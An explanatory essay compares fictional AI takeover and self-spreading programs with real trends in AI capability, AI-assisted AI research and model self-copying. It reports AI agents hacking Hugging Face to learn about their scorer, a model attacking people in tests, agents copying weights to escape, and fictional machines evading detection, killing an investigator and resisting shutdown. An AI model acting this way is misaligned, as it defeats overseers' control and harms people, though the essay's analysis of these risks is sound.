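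In another Lem story, a connection makes a computer know less. In *137 Seconds (Part II)*, published in English translation by the Polish magazine Przekrój, the narrator arranges for a newspaper's typesetting computer to receive false results from a tournament in Rio. The computer copies the false results letter by letter while the teleprinter is connected, but prints the true ones once he disconnects it. No real computer does this. Norman, Edgar and Prometheus look easier to handle than Lem's machines because they can know only what reaches them or what they can work out from it, and people can at least try to control what reaches them.

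### Knowledge first, connection later

Real language models get most of their knowledge before they connect to anything. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, much of it from the public internet. Its developers later train it to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser, and then someone decides what it may connect to.

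The technical report on Kimi K2, a model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, describes training in this order. Moonshot pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and later taught it to work with real and simulated tools. If a token averages four characters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits of text, or half of what Norman took from Files. The narrator of *Galatea 2.2* would need more than 400,000 years to read it aloud at eight hours a day.

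The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that make it up, rather than keeping a copy of the text as Norman does. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, or one for every fifteen tokens it was trained on, which is too few to store the text word for word. A model can usually recite famous passages that appeared many times in its training text, but it may get a detail wrong if that detail appeared only once. Norman can recall a door code exactly but has trouble bringing up the knowledge that suits a question, which the model does much better.

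Novelists did not predict well that widely used chatbots would come first and develop within a few years into agents that make mathematical discoveries. Yu looked for a work from before 2017 that describes this sequence and found none. Tegmark's Prometheus, from 2017, comes close in one respect, because it reads the Web before anyone lets it do business there.

The order changes what a gatekeeper can decide. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Dill can still choose whether to tell the computer about the revolt. A language model's developers have made most of those choices before anyone can talk to it. They can leave a dangerous subject out of the pretraining text, as Dill left out the rebels, but a capable model may work out part of what is missing and may look up the rest once it can search the Web. Withholding knowledge this way therefore also requires withholding access to the Web.

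A connection mainly gives a model information it could not have read in training, such as recent events, private files and the effects of its own actions. OpenAI's agents, for instance, already knew how to hack when they broke into Hugging Face, and they did so mainly to learn about the scorer.

The incidents of 2026 give little reason to hope that wide reading will make a machine good. A model like Mythos 5 has been trained on more moral philosophy and more novels about conscience than any person could read. Yet in the replays of the British test, it attacked even where it could state that a real person would be harmed.

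## Why do fictional machines become so able so suddenly?

Wide reading explains what a fictional machine knows, but rarely how it comes to outclass its builders. Novelists usually explain this in one of two ways. Either the machine grows until it is big enough for a mind to appear, or it uses its existing ability to gain more. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is the best-known novel about growth. Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in the 1990s and put online in 2002, is known as a novel about self-improvement, though its plot is stranger than that.

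### A computer that wakes up

In Heinlein's novel, the Lunar Authority runs the Moon as a penal colony and installs a computer to calculate the paths of cargo ships. The job takes less than one percent of the computer's time, so the Authority keeps giving it more work, along with more memory, links to other computers that it can direct, and banks of "neuristors", which behave like nerve cells. The narrator, a repairman called Mannie, says the human brain has about ten billion neurons. By its third year, the computer has one and a half times that many neuristors. It wakes up, and Mannie names it Mike.

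Mannie's theory is that any brain, whatever it is made of, becomes aware once it has enough connections. Clarke had already used this idea in "Dial F for Frankenstein", but Heinlein adds a number, which now looks too low. Neuroscientists estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Mike became aware with less than a fifth of that number. Heinlein also doesn't explain why extra hardware would produce a person instead of just a faster computer.

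When Mike wakes, he mostly gains a personality. He is lonely and likes jokes, and his first known joke is to issue a janitor an absurdly large pay cheque. His great feats come later, over many months, as he helps Mannie and some friends plan a revolution, poses as an invented politician, and bombards the Earth with rocks from the freight catapult. The Authority has plenty of time to notice but doesn't, because Mike keeps doing his job and Mannie keeps the secret. After an attack from Earth cuts off some of his equipment, the computer still works but Mike no longer answers. Mannie never learns why, but if the computer's size gave rise to Mike's mind, losing part of the computer could have ended it.

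Real AI has not shown a moment like Mike's awakening. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes recent progress as dramatic, perhaps exponential, but a matter of degree, and argues that any dividing line in such rapid, continuous progress would be arbitrary. That seems right about ability, but it doesn't settle whether anything in these systems resembles Mike's loneliness, which no test of ability would detect.

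### New physics in under a minute

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a programmer named Lawrence builds thinking computers bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require them to protect human beings, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. A chip company offers him processors that use a quantum effect to signal one another instantly over distances of up to six miles. He puts ten million of them into a machine called Prime Intellect. In his notes on the novel, Williams equates each processor with a thousand neurons, which gives the machine the equivalent of ten billion neurons, the figure Heinlein used for a brain.

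After Lawrence switches it on, Prime Intellect spends an uneventful first month giving television interviews. Then the company, which wants a weapon, threatens to dismantle it within two months unless it produces results. Prime Intellect has been puzzling over the quantum effect since its first day, and it asks whether a way to extend the effect's range would count as a practical application. Lawrence borrows the classified test data and holds the pages up to Prime Intellect's camera.

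Prime Intellect takes "less than a minute" to find the error in decades of quantum mechanics, work out a theory of all physics, and see that its own chips can move matter from place to place. It tries this on Lawrence's briefcase, which appears in mid-air and crashes onto the table because Prime Intellect has forgotten to hold it up. Moments later it teleports an angry military adviser back to the office he came from.

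Prime Intellect gains its power through a scientific discovery, without redesigning its own mind. The leap is so large because Williams supposes that the universe is itself a big computer, so a machine that understands it can rewrite it. Prime Intellect eventually replaces the physical universe with a simulated one in which nobody can die.

Even so, Lawrence has some time to act. He adds a rule against altering people without their permission, then another against reading their minds, and the machine accepts both. It rejects a third rule, against using technology on anyone's surroundings without permission, because it is already doing something the First Law requires. Lawrence remembers that there is a hospital less than two kilometres away. Despite its new physics, Prime Intellect survives those few minutes because Lawrence, its gatekeeper, lets it. He could go down to the basement and trip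 the circuit breakers, which might still work, but he loves the thing he has made and can't do it.

Williams called his novel's account of how somebody builds an AI unrealistic but necessary to the plot. He wrote a separate essay on the technological singularity, the idea that a machine smarter than people would transform everything at once. In it, he expected a real singularity to level off well below Prime Intellect's abilities, because no amount of intelligence can exploit physical effects that do not exist.

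Max Tegmark's Prometheus is a purer case of self-improvement. Its makers design it to be good at programming AI systems and set it to work on itself, and by the first evening it is on its tenth version.

### Good's argument, and the step it leaves out

The reasoning behind Prometheus goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

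Later supporters are more careful. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion* only that there is "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI in this way.

Their caution is sensible, because Good's premises don't quite imply his conclusion. They establish that the machine is a better designer than we are, but not that it can keep improving on its own work by a useful amount. Each success produces a better designer but also uses up the easiest improvement, so the next problem may be harder. To get an explosion, Good must also assume that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.

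How able a machine becomes depends heavily on how much each later redesign adds. Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 100 on some scale and its first redesign adds 50. The table shows its ability over ten rounds under different assumptions about the later gains.

| Round | Each gain is half the last | Every gain is the same | Each gain is half as big again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
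| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 200 | 225 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 250 | 337.5 |
| 5 | 196.9 | 350 | 759 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 600 | 5,767 |

If a machine starts with an ability of 100, first gains 50, and each later gain is half the one before, it never reaches 200, because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... adds up to at most 100. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, with *r* less than 1, the total gain can't exceed *g* / (1 − *r*). Shrinking gains might still be enough for the machine to get past its keepers. If each gain is nine-tenths of the last, the ceiling is 600, which is six times the machine's starting ability.

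The table also leaves out time. Equal gains at one round a year are steady progress, not an explosion. But if each round takes half as long as the last (a year, then six months, then three months), any number of rounds fits into two years, and equal gains are enough to take the machine past any limit. If the gains halve each round, the total stays below 200 even at this pace. Anyone who argues for an explosion therefore has to address both how big the improvements are and how quickly they come, and Good's short argument doesn't establish either.

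### What a jump does for a plot

Williams's drafts show why a novelist would want a sudden leap in ability. He began the story in 1982 and, according to the Transhumanism Wiki, put it aside because he did not know how to end it. In that first outline, civilisation took "a couple of thousand years" to get from the faster-than-light chip to control of the universe. When he returned to it in 1994, he "compressed things a bit".

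Two thousand years would have left room for rival companies with the same chips, for laws about them, and for many generations of people who could see where the research was going. The minute in the published novel leaves one man in an empty building with a circuit breaker. A sudden jump gives the keepers no time to respond and keeps the cast small. It also means the author doesn't have to work out what the early stages would look like, which is what real keepers would most like to know.

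A story can work without a sudden gain in ability. Hogan's Spartacus learns its defences one at a time, and Vinge's argument against confinement rests on speed rather than on such a gain. Heinlein's Authority has years of warning but doesn't use it.

### Fast growth

The evaluation group METR has a relevant measure, called a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work alone. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person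 would.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

This growth is astonishingly fast compared with almost any other technology, but slow compared with fiction. At that rate, the tasks a model can manage get about 4.5 percent longer each week, and a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or three years, whereas Leinster's Joe needed an afternoon. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and task length grows by less than 10 percent in that time, so in principle people can watch this growth while it happens.

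The estimate of the growth rate is also fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked an earlier METR analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error that large would change when models reach a given level by only about four months.

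A doubling every 3.6 months is an exponential trend. In an explosion of the sort Good described, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the curve would head for infinity at a definite date. METR compared such a curve, called a hyperbola, with the data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. METR's first estimate of the doubling time was about seven months, so growth has sped up since. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found strong evidence of it in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single new technique could have raised the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

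The record up to late 2026 shows very fast growth that has become faster, but no jump like Prime Intellect's. This growth could still feel like a jump in two ways.

The first reason is that tests become too easy to measure further progress. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, and it had to find harder ones. A model that improves beyond the top of the scale looks the same as one that has stopped improving. The second reason is that the public does not see the newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that somebody looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress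 had not changed, apart from one step. That argument fails once the internal models are included. People inside a company may see months of gradual progress that looks sudden to everyone else.

There is also good reason to doubt that the horizon measures what matters outside a test. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark most of them, whereas real work depends on context and on other people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference has badly misled forecasters, and that the gap between benchmark and workplace is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support. In October, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, compared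 with METR's 27 hours. The models are weaker at real work, but they are improving at it quickly, having completed only 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

### AI that helps to build AI

Prometheus redesigns itself in a locked room. The nearest real equivalent is a company whose staff use its models to build the next ones. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to find out how much difference using the models this way makes.

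METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training did not cause the change. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. People still direct the research, and the AI mostly assists them.

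METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic feared that it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much" and notes critics' worry that METR depends on the company's cooperation. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. The doubling is easier to accept, since it rests partly on published test scores that had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

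This is real evidence that AI now measurably helps to make better AI, a part of Good's argument that used to be speculation. It is much weaker evidence for the missing assumption. Making two years' progress every year would be fast but ordinary growth, whereas an explosion requires the factor of two to become four and then eight.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes this distinction by dividing the loop into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research overall, and the extra research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first stage has proved much stronger than expected. The second is doubtful because researchers also need computer time for experiments, and they would still have to wait for it however many AI assistants they had. METR saw no serious bottleneck of this kind within twelve months, but admitted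 that it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but still calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

METR reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's progress had only doubled. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, as people are poor judges of their own productivity. The rest would come from work that was done faster but then had to wait for something else.

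### Who has to agree

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. But they argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on ability. A model may design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

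They also doubt that tests with checkable answers are a good measure of skill at open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

The novels mostly avoid this obstacle. Prime Intellect controls matter directly, so it cures the sick without needing a regulator's approval, and Colossus already controls the missiles when it makes its first demands. Mike is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. He can run a revolution only because the Authority has already connected him to everything, and he still needs Mannie and thousands of others to carry it out.

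Their argument is strongest where a machine needs somebody's consent, as it does to sell a drug or replace a workforce. It applies less to machines that act without consent, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. If a government took a year to pass a law on AI, the time horizon of the models it was regulating would, at the present rate, have grown tenfold since the first draft.

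## How does the machine spread across networks?

An AI system can act only where it is running or where a connection lets it reach. In the 1970s, novelists began to imagine programs that could move from computer to computer over a network. Such programs appear in David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) and Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981). Programmers call a program that copies itself across a network a worm, a name they took from Brunner.

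### Programs that travel

HARLIE is a thinking computer that a psychologist, David Auberson, has guided from childhood towards adulthood. Much of the novel is about its fight against being turned off. Gerrold also describes a program called VIRUS, which telephones numbers at random until another computer answers. The program then installs itself there and erases itself from the first machine. VIRUS is one of the earliest computer viruses in fiction, though Gregory Benford had published a story about one, "The Scarred Man", in 1970.

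A real program of this kind already existed. Bob Thomas of the engineering firm BBN wrote Creeper in 1971 for the Arpanet, the research network that came before the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer, move there with its files and carry on. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of moving. A companion program, Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper to shut down.

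Pursuers have to catch a moving program only once, but if it copies itself, they have to find every copy, because any one they miss can start the spread again.

Nick Haflinger, the hero of Brunner's novel, is on the run from a secret government school in an early twenty-first-century America that depends on its data network. He can program the network from an ordinary push-button telephone. One of his programs, or "tapeworms," protects Hearing Aid, a telephone line where people can unburden themselves without the government listening. His last tapeworm publishes the government's secrets and sends details of official crimes to their victims.

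In a passage that Shoch and Hupp quote, Haflinger explains why nobody can kill such a worm. It consists of segments on many computers, and if somebody disables one, the others fetch a spare from wherever one is stored. The authorities could still get rid of the worm by demolishing the network, but they use the network to govern.

Haflinger's worms have no minds. Donald Byrd, who surveyed fictional computers for the magazine Byte (1981), listed Brunner's novel among stories about "dumb" machines without further comment. The worm spreads because a person wants it to, and Brunner wants readers to be pleased. Two years after Brunner's novel, Ryan wrote about a similar program that develops a will of its own.

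### How P-1 grows

Gregory Burgess, an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Canada, becomes obsessed with taking over the university's IBM mainframe. These mainframes each have a supervisor, a program that controls what all the others can do. Gregory sets one value in the machine to zero so that the hardware treats his program as the supervisor. The university catches him and expels him.

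He gets his next idea from a magazine article about teaching matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. A player keeps a box for each situation in the game, filled with coloured beads that stand for moves, and chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. The player removes the beads that led to a loss, and after a win adds more beads of the colours drawn. The bad moves gradually disappear, though nothing in the boxes understands the game.

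Gregory applies the method to breaking into computers. His program has a large stock of alternative subroutines and replaces those that fail. Byrd estimates from the amount of magnetic tape it fills that the stock comes to about 800,000 lines. Gregory then gives the program a broader goal, acquiring storage, which it pursues in a cycle:

1. It looks for a link from the computer it is on to another one.
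2. It tries to take over the supervisor there, and remembers what failed so that it can do better next time.
3. If it gets in, it copies itself across with everything it has learned.
4. It takes as much storage as it can without interrupting the host's own work.

It also has to avoid detection, and should delete itself from a host if its presence would cause trouble there.

Gregory starts the program on 14 September 1974 from a computer he has rented time on. Two days later, it controls 114 computers. Gregory becomes frightened and sends in a routine to destroy it. The routine fails, but the program stops responding to him, so he assumes that it has gone.

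Going from one computer to 114 in two days means doubling about every seven hours. At that pace the program would have 20,000 in a little over four days. In fact it has about 7,700 after two years and reaches 20,000 only in 1977. A worm has to slow down eventually because more and more of the computers it finds already belong to it. If it holds *N* of the *K* computers it can reach, and each copy tries new ones at a rate *r*, then

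growth = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

The last term is close to 1 at the start, when nearly every computer is free, and falls to zero when none is left. But this effect alone would have delayed the program by only a couple of days. With *K* at 20,000 from the beginning, the program would have held almost all the computers within a week. More likely, *K* was small in 1974 because few mainframes had links to others. The program's skill therefore matters less than how many computers people have connected. It later discovers telephone switching systems, which let it reach many more computers.

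Three years after the experiment, Gregory is working for an American software company when the program, which now calls itself P-1 and writes fluent English, asks for him at the operator's terminal. He at first takes it for a person at a distant site. He types his old status command and learns that P-1 controls nearly every computer in the United States, 20,000 mainframes with 5,800 megabytes of memory in all.

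P-1 explains that its search for storage worked like hunger, and its avoidance of detection like fear. Once it had enough memory, these drives made it self-aware. Heinlein's Mike also becomes self-aware when he gets big enough, but Ryan's version has the advantage of explaining why the new mind wants anything, since P-1 wants what Gregory told it to look for.

### Why it wants to be in one place

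Divided among 20,000 computers, P-1's 5,800 MB comes to 0.29 MB each, about enough for the text of a short novel. A good telephone line in 1977 carried about 9,600 bits a second, so sending one computer's share to another would take four minutes. Gathering all of it over a single line would take 56 days, but P-1 talks without any such delay in Ryan's novel.

P-1 also depends on 20,000 sets of owners, any of whom can switch off or replace a machine. A power failure can shut down all the machines in a city at once. P-1 comes to see people and power cuts as its main dangers.

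P-1 therefore wants Pi-Delta, a secret US government installation that can run for long periods without outside support. It also wants Crysto, a new kind of memory, much faster than ordinary memory, that a scientist named Hundley is developing. A Crysto unit of 4 gigabytes (GB), or 4,000 MB, would hold all of P-1. P-1 already occupies 5,800 MB, but the figures are compatible because that total includes a copy of the basic program on each host. If the duplicated part were 0.09 MB per host, removing the duplicates would save the other 1,800 MB.

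P-1 has broken into almost every computer in the country, but Pi-Delta's security procedures keep it from taking control there, and it cannot get a 4 GB Crysto unit through the network because nobody has built one. It needs people to build the unit and carry it inside, so it finds Gregory and gives him money to start a company, much as Wintermute hires Case.

The attempt on Pi-Delta also brings in a Navy investigator, Burke, who works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to the installation and persuade P-1 to act as its security monitor. P-1 judges Burke dangerous and alters the display on a flight controller's screen, and the controller's instructions send Burke's plane into the ground.

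The army then attacks. P-1 tries to leave over microwave links until soldiers destroy the antennas. Gregory is killed trying to save the computers, and P-1 blows up the building. Months later, his widow Linda types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo, and P-1 tells her in pig Latin to cool it.

P-1 was right that living in small pieces had weaknesses, but it overlooked that this also made it hard to find. At Pi-Delta, it has the speed it wanted, but its enemies now know where to attack it. Part of P-1 survives because it was also in places the army did not know about.

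### Could the mainframes have held a mind?

Byrd preferred Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* to Ryan's novel because he thought Hogan understood the real problems of AI, while Ryan either did not know about them or did not care. Hogan's machine has a limited knowledge of the world, taught to it by people, whereas Ryan's P-1 teaches itself an enormous amount and overrides its programming within 48 hours.

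This criticism is fair. A matchbox can learn to choose well from moves that somebody has already listed, but it cannot add a new one. Ryan deals with this by giving P-1 a "routine generator" that writes whatever program P-1 needs, which he says provides creativity. The passages that Byrd quotes describe what the generator does, but not how it works. AI models now routinely write programs from a description, so Ryan identified the right missing part, although neither he nor anyone else in 1977 knew how to build it.

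Byrd also thought it unrealistic to expect such a mind from IBM mainframes of the 1970s, and suggested that Ryan could have set the novel in the 1990s and invented future IBM computers. He now looks too pessimistic about storage. A small language model with eight billion weights can hold a fluent conversation, and at half a byte per weight it fills 4 GB, which happens to be the capacity of the Crysto unit.

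A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 16 billion, to produce each token. If each of P-1's 20,000 mainframes did a million operations a second, which is generous, the whole network would manage 20 billion, enough for a little over one token a second. Even that would require the mainframes to work together perfectly, which telephone lines would have prevented.

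P-1's network might have had room for a mind that was already trained, but it could not have trained one in three years by any method now known. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so training an eight-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens requires about 7 × 10²³ operations. P-1's network would need more than a million years to perform them.

### The program that wrote letters

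Like P-1, the program Domino in Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1976) grows out of a telephone trick. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it starts as a way to get free calls and ends up overseeing the world's network.

In Vinge's *True Names*, the program grows because someone forgot about it. The characters are hackers who call themselves warlocks and meet in a shared virtual reality. They hide their legal names because anyone who learns one can blackmail or kill its owner. US officials learn that the warlock Mr. Slippery is Roger Pollack, a California novelist, and force him to investigate the Mailman, a newcomer who is secretly taking over databases and recruiting other warlocks.

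The Mailman communicates only in writing and takes a long time to reply. Pollack and another warlock, Erythrina, begin to suspect that it is an alien invader. To fight it, they get the government's permission to take over computing power around the world, which briefly makes them more powerful than any warlock before them. The battle spreads to real weapons and wrecks so many computer systems that it causes a worldwide depression. They destroy the Mailman's copies and, though tempted to keep their power, give it up.

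Erythrina, an elderly programmer named Debbie Charteris, later tells Pollack that the Mailman was a program the National Security Agency had been developing to protect government systems. Someone left it running by mistake, and it slowly grew. It could not imitate a human in live conversation, so it wrote letters, which gave it time to work out its answers.

The Mailman is slower than the people it deceives, unlike the fast-thinking prisoner in Vinge's later essay. It succeeds because nobody is looking for it, so it has no need to hurry. The weakness is that the Mailman must keep finding computing power without the owners of that power noticing the loss. Vinge's story is at least consistent on this point, because the delays make Pollack suspicious.

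Charteris is losing her memory and has kept the core of the defeated program. She is gradually moving her personality into it, and expects to live on in the network and keep talking to Pollack after her body dies.

### The worm at Xerox

By the time *True Names* appeared, Shoch and Hupp had built worms at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. The centre had more than a hundred Alto desktop computers on one network, many of which only ran memory tests at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted a program that could spread into idle computers overnight and withdraw when people came to work.

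Shoch and Hupp had first compared this idea to *The Blob*, a film about a growing mass of jelly. A colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out the resemblance to Brunner's tapeworms, which led to the name "worm". Brunner's novel contributed less to the engineering. Shoch and Hupp considered its all-powerful worm far beyond what anyone could build, and they credited Creeper and other Arpanet programs with suggesting some of the methods. They did recommend *The Adolescence of P-1* to readers interested in both science fiction and programs that run on many machines.

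Their worm spread only to idle computers. The part running on one computer, called a segment, went through the network's addresses and checked whether each machine was free. When it found an idle one, it sent a request to restart and load the next program from the network, then supplied a copy of itself. Nobody could take over an Alto from outside while it was running another program, so the worm needed the machine to accept its restart request, whereas P-1 begins by taking over the supervisor. The researchers also left out any code for writing to a disk, so the worm could not damage files that a user had left in the machine.

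A worm's segments sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others replaced it. With *n* segments, each round of reports takes *n* × (*n* − 1) messages. That is 6 for a worm of three segments but 9,900 for a hundred, so the researchers often used several small worms for large jobs. P-1, with 20,000 hosts, would have needed about 400 million messages a round, enough telephone traffic for somebody to notice.

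The worms did five jobs. The simplest, the "Existential" worm, only had to keep running while its segments shut down at random, as they were programmed to do. A second put a cartoon of the day on people's screens. A third was an alarm clock that telephoned people to wake them and would still work if one computer failed. The fourth divided the work of drawing animations, such as a walk through a cave, among several computers. The last was the most useful, because it loaded a test program into as many as 120 computers and checked which pairs had trouble communicating.

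One night, the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly before the worm took it over and crashed it again. They guessed that a copy of the program had been damaged crossing the network and could no longer start properly, so each new segment failed and the worm searched for another. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, and nobody could tell which ones still held a working segment.

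The researchers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message that stopped every worm. About a hundred dead computers remained around the building. Afterwards the researchers wrote a "worm watcher", which shut a worm down if it grew past a set limit, and later worms ran without trouble for weeks.

In the novels, a program usually improves as it spreads. P-1, for example, carries what it has learned to each new host. The real Xerox worm got worse as it spread because copying let one small fault do a great deal of damage, even though the program had no mind, no enemies and nothing to gain.

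The internet worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988 had a related defect. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway. Copies piled up and slowed the machines severely, which also exposed the worm. P-1 uses only the capacity its hosts can spare, but real worms have often used more.

Gregory also has a way to stop his program, but it no longer works when he needs it. The Xerox worm could not learn, so its response to the stop message could not change overnight. A program that rewrites its own routines to avoid detection might well rewrite the one that obeys a stop command.

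### Copies that disagree

Shoch and Hupp describe a smaller problem. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody disconnects the middle. Each segment treats the other as lost and replaces it, so there are two worms when the connection returns. A mind that spread in the same way could, oddly, become two minds.

In Liu Cixin's *China 2185*, finished in 1989, an entire electorate releases the confined programs, whereas in most containment-failure stories a single gatekeeper gives in. An engineer scans the brains of Mao Zedong and five other dead men and brings them back as programs. The authorities keep them on a secure computer while experts study them, and the programs demand recognition as citizens. When the Chinese public learns in a national online assembly that the programs are imprisoned, people are outraged and vote to give them access to the whole country's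 network.

Mao causes no trouble, but one of the others, an old man who killed himself after a quarrel with his great-grandson, is still disgusted by modern life. He copies himself repeatedly, and the copies establish a state on the network, the Republic of Huaxia. They take over the country's automatic systems, close nightclubs and lecture people on sexual morality. Other powers fear that the software will spread abroad. International rules allow them to sterilise an infected country with nuclear weapons if it does not remove the danger within two hours.

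China's president tries to persuade the old man to delete himself. Even if the old man agreed, the problem would remain, because each copy has become a separate person who can refuse, and no Huaxian can surrender for the rest. P-1, by contrast, can bargain on behalf of all its parts, so Gregory needs to convince only one mind.

Liu's president finally cuts off the power to the whole country. This destroys the republic, but it also kills many people and ruins much of China's industry. Leinster's technician said in 1946 that the consequences of turning off the tank would be too severe, and Liu's president faces such consequences. Her method works only because the copies have not crossed the border and exist in working memory, whereas a program saved on disk would come back when the power did.

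Scholars have mostly read the novel as political. Song (2015), in *After 1989*, makes it a main text in a study of how newer Chinese science fiction varies the genre's older utopianism. The article *八十年代的現代性想像* ("Imagining Modernity in the 1980s") calls it China's first political cyberpunk novel and attributes the war between the two states to modern nationalism and an older loyalty to Chinese culture. That reading fits the copies' behavior, because copying gives the old man numbers and power but doesn't change the aims he had when he died.

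According to e-flux, Liu published the book in February 1989, but it has apparently never had an official printed edition. Readers know it from copies online.

### What a copy needs now

A modern AI model is mostly a set of files containing its weights. Anyone who has the files and a suitable computer can run a copy. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, which means people can download these files. At one byte for each of its trillion or so weights, a copy takes about 1,000 GB, which is 172 times all the memory P-1 ever had. Ryan's mainframes contribute 0.29 MB each, so more than three million of them would be needed to hold it.

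| What has to travel | Size | Time at 9,600 bits a second (1977) | Time at a billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1's share of one mainframe | 0.29 MB | 4 minutes | 0.002 seconds |
| All of P-1 | 5,800 MB | 56 days | 46 seconds |
| A small language model | 4 GB | 39 days | 32 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 GB | 26 years | 2.2 hours |

Moving even a very large model over a fast connection is now practical, but running it somewhere else is harder. To answer at a useful speed, a model like Kimi K2 needs all its weights in fast memory, and a home computer with 16 GB has room for less than a sixtieth of them. The model could be split among many home computers, but they would have to exchange data for every token, which would make it very slow for the same reason that P-1 should have been. In practice, the model needs a server with several expensive processors, and the server's owner is likely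 to notice if somebody else is using them.

A small model is much easier to hide because it fits on an ordinary laptop, but it is also far less capable. P-1 doesn't face this tradeoff, because Ryan gives it the intelligence of the whole network while it takes up almost no room on any one machine.

Researchers have shown in controlled tests that some AI agents can copy a model's files to another computer and start it there. These tests provide little evidence about whether the copy could keep running for long if the system's owners were trying to remove it.

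Real AI models have mostly spread because people wanted them. People download open-weight models and install them on their own computers, so the program doesn't need to find a way in. Once thousands of people have the files, the developer cannot recall them. Brunner's worm survives because a spare segment is always stored somewhere. Open-weight models survive in much the same way, except that people store the copies.

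Most people never download a model. They use a website or an app that sends their words to a data centre and returns an answer. The weights stay in the data centre, and the company can change the model or turn it off for everyone at once. Leinster's Joe, which reaches every screen in the country from one living room, is closer to this arrangement than P-1 is. As with Joe, switching the model off becomes harder as more people depend on it.

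### Taking over other agents

Craig Stanfill, who has a doctorate in computer science and a long career in AI, sets his novel *Carbon Zero* (2026) in and around Boston about ten years from now. The head of a company called Intelligenics Labs controls an AI agent named Xerxes. According to a Townhall column that also offers readers a discount on the book, Xerxes escapes from its creators and takes over other AI agents as it roams the world's servers. It therefore has much less need to copy itself.

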